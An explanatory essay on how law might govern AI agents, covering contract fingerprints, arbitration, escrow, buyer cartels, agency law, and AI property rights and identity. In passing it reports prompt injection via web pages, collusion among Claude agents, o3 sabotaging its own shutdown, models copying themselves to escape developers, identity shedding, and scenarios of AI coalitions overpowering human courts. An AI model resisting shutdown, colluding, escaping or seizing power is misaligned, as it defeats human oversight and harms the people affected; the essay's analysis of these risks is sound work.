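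Contract law supports the same conclusion. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, allows software agents to form contracts even if no person reviewed the terms. It also lets people cancel a purchase they made by mistake while dealing with someone else's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly. This protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, but it does not clearly protect one whose own agent makes the same mistake. Private terms can settle such cases in the operator's favour. Circle, for example, applies its terms for Arc, its blockchain network, to any AI agent that acts on a user's behalf or uses the user's credentials.

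The hardest case is an agent that buys something useless because a stranger planted instructions in a web page. The principal never wanted the purchase, but an honest seller had no way to know that. A signed mandate helps decide who bears the loss. If it allows 200 dollars for a snowboard and the agent spends 900 on tungsten, the seller should bear the loss because it could have checked the limit. If the agent buys a bad snowboard for 190 dollars, the seller can cite the mandate in its defense.

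### A record that both sides keep

A dispute of this kind is hard to settle if nobody can show what the agents agreed. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, and the company Integra Ledger launched an open standard for such evidence on 24 June 2026. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains how it works:

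1. The seller publishes its terms and quotes a fingerprint for them. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the exact text, so changing a single word produces a different code.
2. The buyer's agent retrieves the terms, computes the fingerprint itself and compares the two.
3. If they match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, and the fingerprint becomes part of the payment record.
4. Each side keeps its own copy of the terms. In a dispute, either can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the one in the payment record.

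No central company holds the terms, and neither side has to trust the other's files, because a party that alters its copy after the sale will produce the wrong fingerprint. This removes one of the powers that the dishonest host abused in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, the power to rewrite the only log. Nobody can reconstruct a contract from its fingerprint, so the fingerprint in the payment record is useful only if at least one side keeps the text.

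The fingerprint also shows only what the parties promised. Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice* illustrates the standard with an invented case where a hospital's agent buys an MRI scanner for $185,000 and the wrong equipment arrives. The terms establish which scanner the hospital should have received, but someone still has to inspect the equipment that arrived.

The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable. The parties choose the governing law and how to resolve disputes, and a draft of the specification, Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, lists arbitration, escrow and reputation systems among the options. In practice, whoever writes the terms may make these choices. In one Legal Context Protocol example, the seller names the Association's commercial arbitration rules and New York as the jurisdiction, while the buyer's policy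 requires only that some path to a remedy exists. A buyer's agent can refuse a deal over a clause it dislikes, but this is little help if all sellers use the same clause. The Association also has a commercial interest in the standard, since it sells a service that the contracts can name. The parties can name a competitor instead, which reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

Cost rules out arbitration for most small trades. An early version of the Legal Context Protocol site uses automated requests priced at a tenth of a cent as an example of deals that need no signature. If filing a complaint cost 1 dollar, more than a thousand such requests would have to fail before complaining was worthwhile. The draft specification therefore suggests that a trusted program compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment.

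### Arbitrators, human and artificial

Parties that choose the American Arbitration Association get a human decision-maker, who may have help from AI. Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) describes the Association's "AI Arbitrator", a tool for construction disputes argued only in documents. It summarises the case and drafts an award for review. Bloomberg Law's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) confirms that humans make the final decision and reports that lawyers face new questions about how much automation the century-old federal arbitration law permits.

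Human review matters because arbitration depends on the courts for enforcement. A winner can ask a court to turn an award into a judgment, which can be enforced against the losing company's assets as well as the balance in its agent's wallet. Courts can also refuse, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI.

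Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a different scheme in an interview published on 17 October 2026. When a person or an agent hires another agent and disputes its work, AI jurors or arbitrators would assess the work alongside human ones, and their decision would determine whether the payment goes through. According to EconoTimes, Allaire did not present this as an existing service. He also mentioned staking, in which participants put up money that they can lose. Staking could give jurors a reason to be careful, but jurors are commonly judged by whether they agree with the majority, and jurors built on the same model would tend to agree even when they are all wrong.

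Such a panel would not need a court to carry out its decision, because it would control the disputed payment. Circle had already published similar software, the Refund Protocol. CryptoSlate's *Circle introduces Refund Protocol to enable dispute resolution in stablecoin payments* explains that the protocol holds a payment in escrow for a fixed period. During that time, an arbiter can return the money to the buyer but cannot take it. Afterward, the seller can withdraw it unless a dispute is still open. Circle listed malicious arbiters and the cost of leaving money idle among the remaining problems.

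A small company, SwarmSync.AI, has proposed a more general procedure. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, notes that cryptographic proof of a transaction does not show that anyone fulfilled the contract. An agent can prove that it sent a report on time even if the report is worthless. Arbitrators, who may be people or models, would therefore look at the work and release, refund or split the money in escrow. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body and which has no official standing. A similar draft, the *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), was due to expire in April 2026.

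| Scheme | Who holds the record | Who decides | Remedy | Decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Context Protocol | each party, with a fingerprint in the payment record | whoever the contract names | whatever that forum can order | none reported |
| Circle's Refund Protocol | the blockchain, for payments | an arbiter | refund from escrow | none reported |
| Circle's proposed panel | not announced | AI and human arbitrators | release or refusal of payment | none, not live in October 2026 |
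| ADRP | signed proofs of the transaction | human or AI arbitrators | release, refund or split of escrow | none reported |

Escrow partly solves the problem of agents with nothing to lose, because the buyer has already handed over the money and the seller has not yet received it. But it also limits the remedy to the amount held. Suppose an agent charges 20 dollars to move a database and destroys data worth 500 dollars. A refund leaves the customer 500 dollars short, so risky work would still require a deposit or a claim against the seller's principal.

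### Purchasing agents that agree on a price ceiling

All of these schemes serve the parties to a contract. Baronchelli (2026) asks in *Who governs the swarm?* whether people harmed by the combined effect of many agents' deals can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms. When agents fix prices, though, the victims can already turn to competition law.

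Suppose four suppliers can each clean one dataset, at costs of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and four companies each value a clean dataset at 100. If the companies' agents compete and the price is 80, all four suppliers sell. The companies gain 80 in total and the suppliers gain 120. If the agents instead agree never to pay more than 50, only the two cheapest suppliers sell, and the companies gain 100 and the suppliers 40. The ceiling raises the companies' combined gain by 20 but reduces the total gain by 60, from 200 to 140.

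The law treats an agreement among buyers to keep prices low much like a sellers' cartel. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. In 1948 the Supreme Court applied it to sugar refiners accused of agreeing on what they would pay for beets, although the victims were growers rather than consumers. The European Union's treaty expressly bans agreements that fix purchase prices. A company may legally set a price limit for its own agent, because no competitor has agreed to it. Companies may often buy jointly too, for instance through a cooperative that openly negotiates one contract for all its members. Authorities generally judge these arrangements by their effects.

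It is less clear when a company is liable for an agreement that its agent made unprompted. The closest European precedent is a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on human contractors. Under that ruling, a company is liable for a contractor's part in a cartel if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk. A company whose purchasing agent follows the company's prompt seems to meet the first condition. The third is also becoming easier to meet. Anthropic has published evidence of collusion among Claude agents, so a company that lets such agents talk to its competitors' agents can hardly call collusion unforeseeable.

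Competition law is harder to apply to agents that never communicate. The firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment divided a market only by watching past results, and US law generally lets competitors adapt to one another without an agreement. Agents that negotiate a ceiling leave messages, which give investigators better evidence than most human cartels do.

An operator can break the same law by writing a cap on discounts into a market's rules. In another 2016 case, the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies through the system's internal mail that it would cap their discounts at 3%, and the software then applied the cap. The Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the agreement unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. If a company's AI purchasing agent receives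 a similar notice, the company's staff may never see it. It is safer to have the agent forward any proposal about common prices to a person, who can object in time.

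## Legal arguments about AI systems as owners and defendants

Competition law, card rules and arbitration clauses all apply to the person or company behind an AI agent rather than to the agent itself. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer, and the airline then argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for what its agents said. As Desai and Riedl recount in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), this argument amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected the defence.

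If that argument had succeeded, the customer would have had nobody to collect from, because the chatbot owned nothing. Some scholars nevertheless want AI systems to be liable themselves, as long as they have assets to lose. Others go further and argue that AI systems should own property and make contracts for their own purposes.

### Holding only the principal responsible

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it and the economics of delegation to describe what can go wrong when a person hands a task to an AI agent. The agent may have information that the person lacks, has to use discretion, may serve someone else's interests, and may pass work on to other agents. One of the paper's examples is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, which doesn't specify which methods are acceptable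 or when the agent has to ask for consent.

The law fills such gaps with implied authority, which lets an agent do what it reasonably understands the principal to want. In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, an assistant must get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant may choose a courier that charges 150 dollars over one that charges 100, because the principal set no limit. In a similar example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), an assistant given a limit of 100 dollars would owe the extra 50. An agent must also be loyal, so if it has 10,000 dollars to buy goods and finds them for 9,000, it may not keep the difference. An agent that hides whom it works for becomes a party to the contract, which gives it a reason to name its principal to the seller.

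These rules work on agents that can lose money, but an AI agent that overspends by 50 dollars usually has no money of its own. Kolt adds that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law is more useful as a list of harms to avoid, and that software can prevent many of them. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests something from another. An agent can do only what the other program's API accepts, so a pizzeria's website can refuse an order for a thousand pizzas whatever the agent intended. Programmers can also make an AI agent report to its principal and leave it little room to disobey, while a human agent can keep quiet.

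However, an interface cannot be used to check whether a valid order is a good one. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 and for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. They propose training agents to be loyal to their users. But the company responsible for the training may profit from the disloyalty, so a legal duty on that company seems necessary too.

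Desai and Riedl also argue that software is not aware of penalties in the way a rational person is. The evidence on language-model agents is mixed. Offences fell in several experiments when penalties were announced, but punishment did not stop Anchor, the agent told to create conflict in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town. These uneven responses are a good reason to prefer technical limits where possible.

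Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, object that holding human principals liable leaves gaps. The principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful principal cannot foresee or monitor every decision an AI makes. They compare this approach to a legal system in which, if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, the victims' families could hold only Wal-Mart liable.

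The gaps are real, but liability can still deter harm that the principal could not practicably have prevented, because the principal decides whether to use the agent at all. Arbel and colleagues go too far when they write that liability deters nothing in such cases. Suppose an agent earns its principal 30 and causes an expected harm of 50 that no monitoring would reduce. A principal who has to pay for all harm will switch the agent off, while one who pays only for harm caused by carelessness will keep it running.

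Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control, and that even strict liability for defective products has exceptions. They expect AI agents to require new liability rules.

### Registered agents with assets of their own

A court also has to know who the parties are. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity had to be invented. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BC, partly to collect taxes. Companies today must register with a state before they can use its courts, but AI agents have no comparable system.

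Hadfield and Koh describe two ways the law could assign responsibility for an AI agent's actions. It could require a person or company to register each agent and answer for everything it does, though the problem of unforeseeable actions would remain. Or it could make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with assets in its own name that a court can seize.

The second approach is difficult because somebody has to supply the assets. Suppose a company puts 60 into its agent's account, and the agent destroys data worth 500. If the company is liable for its agent, the victim can collect 500. If the agent is a separate legal person and its owner has limited liability, the victim can collect only 60. Desai and Riedl warn that legal personhood would create these liability shields and could erode accountability. A compulsory deposit makes an agent less judgment-proof, but only up to the amount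 deposited.

Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, note a precedent for suing a thing: maritime law has long treated ships as entities that can be liable even when their owners are distant or unknown. This works partly because a ship is valuable and a court can hold it in port until somebody pays. A copy of a program, by contrast, may be worth nothing to a creditor, and its owner can start another within seconds.

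Whoever runs a registry would also have to decide how long to keep an agent's record. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist permanently. Long records help others avoid cheats, but they can also drive too much business to a few agents with long, favourable histories. Agents might also falsify their records or, if the rules allow it, sell them.

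Hadfield and Koh also suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure. Where the possible damage is very large, a licence has an advantage over seizable assets because a regulator can refuse the licence before any harm occurs.

### Property as a reason to keep the peace

A deposit gives an AI agent assets mainly so that a court can take them away. Goldstein and Salib have a more ambitious purpose in an earlier paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, where they argue that advanced AI systems with rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage would have less reason to attack humans.

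In their model, humans and AIs have conflicting goals, and each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The table uses invented numbers to show the problem. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AIs'.

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1. Goldstein and Salib think a right not to be harmed would change little on its own.

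Suppose the two sides can also trade under enforceable contracts. An AI might sell research and spend its earnings on things people make. Each deal is small, but together they are worth 4 to each side over the years. Lasting peace is then worth 7 to each side, more than the 5 an attacker would get from a surprise attack, which would end all trade. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns, and both sides need contract rights to rely on each other's promises.

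Trade does not remove the danger entirely, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Peace also depends on trade staying valuable. If human work became nearly worthless to the AIs, so that they gained only 1 from trade, peace would be worth 4 to them and they would again do better by launching a surprise attack. Guive makes a similar point in *The case for AI property rights*, noting that Goldstein and Salib assume AIs will want to buy human labour.

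The economist Robin Hanson's 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, does not rely on this assumption. Hanson argued that humans should care more about sharing a system of law with future robots than about sharing values with them. People who choose a country to retire to may have no skills to offer there, and they mostly need the country to respect their property. The argument requires robots to apply the same law to humans as they apply among themselves.

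Guive tries to explain why AIs would respect human property. Property works as a focal point, an arrangement people keep to because they expect others to. Alaska's wealth, not counting federal property, is about 1 trillion dollars, and the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take it. In Guive's view, the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, and the economy would suffer badly. Similarly, AIs that seized human property would each have to fear being next, even if humans lived entirely off their investments and did no useful work.

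Guive says this argument holds only if the AIs would lose more than they would gain by switching to another focal point. They might be tempted to switch to property rights for a single superintelligent system, for agents with a superhuman ability to coordinate, or for AIs only.

The historical evidence is mixed. Guive cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish private trade between 1918 and 1921, which ended in economic failure, but that was an attack on property in general. A closer parallel is the removal of the Cherokees, whose lands the United States took despite its treaties with them. Guive argues that this hurt the United States by making other tribes less willing to trust its offers. But the argument about AIs requires that the settlers began to fear for their own property, and Guive gives no evidence that they did. People can apparently deny one group the protection of property law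 and still trust that law among themselves.

Guive also expects property rights to improve how companies train AI systems. If an AI could keep its wages, a company would recover its costs only from an AI that wanted to repay them, so the company would have a stronger commercial reason to give its AIs the right goals. This incentive may be weaker than Guive hopes, because an AI that can make contracts can also sign a loan that a court will enforce, and the company could then recover its costs even if the AI did not want to repay them.

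### Agents that can overpower the court

A serious objection to these proposals is that property rights restrain AIs only while humans could restrain them anyway. Suppose a group of AIs can defeat any human court or army, no longer needs anything that humans sell, and can make reliable agreements among its members. The group can then keep property law for its members and exclude humans from it. Members don't have to fear losing their own property next, because the agreement protects them and never covered humans. A court cannot seize the group's assets if the group controls the servers and payment systems, and years of lawful trade may have paid for the group's power in the first place.

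Guive considers a single dominant AI unlikely, because it would probably require AI software to improve itself at an accelerating rate. Progress accelerates if the software's efficiency doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. Guive thinks there is perhaps an even chance that this has been true recently, but puts the chance of runaway improvement at only 5–10%, because earlier progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data.

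These are personal estimates that Guive last edited in January 2026, based on data that Guive calls extremely noisy. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to a company statement that Desai and Riedl cite. That is a reason to give the low estimate less weight, though it doesn't measure how much progress speeds up further progress.

A group of AIs would have to coordinate, and Guive doubts that they could do so perfectly. Even rational parties can fail to agree when they have private information or cannot commit to future actions. An AI could let others inspect its neural network, but nobody can yet reliably tell from a network what it will do. The parties might jointly build a program to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

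Hadfield and Koh mention contrary theoretical work, in which programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma without a court or any future dealings. Today's neural networks are opaque, so the theory doesn't fit them well. But the group in the objection needs only enough coordination to win and to keep its members' trust afterwards.

Guive also points out that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet doesn't take his property. This comparison doesn't answer the objection, because a state more powerful than Amazon protects the ice cream seller. Guive's better reply is that AIs will probably enter the economy gradually and work in organisations that also include people, which would make coalitions less likely to divide AIs from humans. Denying rights to all AIs would make that division more obvious, and Guive notes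 that some slave revolts ended in massacres of free people.

Arbel and colleagues reply that AIs able to earn money lawfully would gain less from rebellion, that courts could confiscate the assets of dangerous AIs, and that AIs profiting from trade would help to stop a rebel. Confiscation requires the power that, according to the objection, courts will lack. Help from other AIs is more promising, since a rebel would have to defeat them as well as humans. But this reply fails if those AIs would gain more by joining the rebellion.

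None of these replies explains what would protect humans once their work has no value to AIs and a coalition of AIs can defeat humans. Until then, the rights could make lawful behaviour more attractive to AIs. The experiments with language-model agents provide little evidence about this, because the agents had no realistic way to overthrow the system that enforced the rules.

### Which AI did it?

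If AI systems are to own property or pay damages, the law also has to tell them apart. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the user's home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

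Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AIs. Thin identity links each action to a responsible human. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that made the decision.

The paper illustrates thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will happily take the punishment while Betty carries on, so a court has to punish both. The law should therefore count agents by their goals, treating copies that work as one as a single agent and copies that compete as separate agents.

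Some evidence suggests that the right unit varies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told in the prompt that no other copy existed. This may mean that whether copies survive affects how some models act, although a small change in wording can change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

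### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues' solution avoids counting AIs directly. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and it would work as follows:

1. The human owners register the company. A public registry lists them, along with the codes that others need to check the company's digital signatures.
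2. An AI manager receives the master key, which lets it act for the company in every matter.
3. The manager can give other AIs limited permissions. One copy may look at network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to 100 dollars.
4. Anyone who deals with one of these AIs checks its signature and its permissions.
5. If the signature is valid, the act legally belongs to the company. The company cannot blame a disobedient copy, because the law doesn't recognise the copy as a separate agent.

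The registry solves thin identity by linking each signed act to an owner. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose no more than their stake. Courts could still reach an owner's other assets in some cases, for example if the owner had given the company too little capital or used it for fraud.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone inspecting the AIs' goals. Every AI needs resources, above all computing power, so a manager that hands the master key to an AI with different goals may lose everything. Managers therefore have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to give the rest narrow permissions. Some managers will make mistakes, but their companies will run out of money and disappear. The surviving companies should behave like single agents with something to lose.

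This seems plausible for AIs that pursue long-term goals, but an AI created for a single short task has little reason to protect a company's future. Bankruptcy is also a slow and harmful way to eliminate bad managers, because each failed company may leave victims it cannot pay. A company can also survive by hiding the damage it does instead of avoiding it.

In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues concede a further problem with ownership. If the AIs' goals differ from the owner's, the owner may take all the assets as dividends and close the company, so the AIs have little to gain from managing the assets well. An owner might rationally let successful AIs spend part of the profits on their own goals, but the proposal does not require this.

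Arbel and colleagues rightly doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI. Some AIs will lie about their identity, some customers will prefer anonymity, and others will avoid asking. The law would therefore have to require AI agents to register and businesses to check that they have. A model that copied itself to another server to escape its developer would then find it hard to buy computing power lawfully, though it might steal some or find a seller who doesn't check.

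Registration must also stop agents from leaving their debts behind. Chaffer and colleagues use the term "identity shedding" for when an agent takes a new identity to drop its liabilities and bad reputation but keeps its money and abilities. They propose credentials that an agent cannot transfer, which prevents it from selling a clean record. However, a copy of the agent could still apply for new credentials, just as a bidder can register under false names. To prevent this, the registry would have to link the new credentials to the same owner, who might hide behind someone else.

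### One act of copying under three sets of rules

The company that Arbel and colleagues describe can make a thousand copies of its AIs and still count as one participant. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much the choice of how to count copies affects who exists in an economy. Sixteen providers sell route planning to eight customers. The simulation makes an exact copy of each provider's planning software, and the providers and copies complete 64 prepaid tasks on four compute slots.

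Three sets of rules treat the copies differently:

| What the copy is | Who has to do the task | Who gets paid | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new independent supplier | the supplier that takes it | that supplier | 40 |
| Extra capacity that the original provider licenses | a temporary program with no account | the original provider | 24 |
| A successor to the original provider | the provider and its successor jointly | whichever does the work | 40 |

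The 40 participants are the 16 providers, 16 copies and 8 customers. Under the licensing rule, the copies don't count, which leaves 24. The successor rule also gives 40, but under it, the copies take over the original provider's standing commitment but not its money or later history. Every task had the same route, result and completion time under all three sets of rules, so the differences in the count were purely legal.

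The count matters when other rules depend on it, such as a request limit or a vote for each participant. Under every arrangement except licensing, a provider could then copy itself to gain a second quota or an extra vote.

The simulation shows that computers can carry out all three sets of rules, but not which works best. Gurney states that it has no bearing on efficiency, incentives, equilibrium or realism. The providers did not decide whether to copy themselves, so the simulation could not show whether they would do so to escape a debt or gain a vote. They also started with empty accounts, so it made no difference that successors do not inherit money.

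Every task also succeeded, so no customer had to find out who was liable for a failure. Under the licensing rule, the duty to do the task falls on a temporary program that has no account and disappears afterwards, while the original provider collects the payment. Unless another rule made the provider liable for the program's failures, a customer who received a bad route would have a claim against a program that owned nothing and no longer existed.
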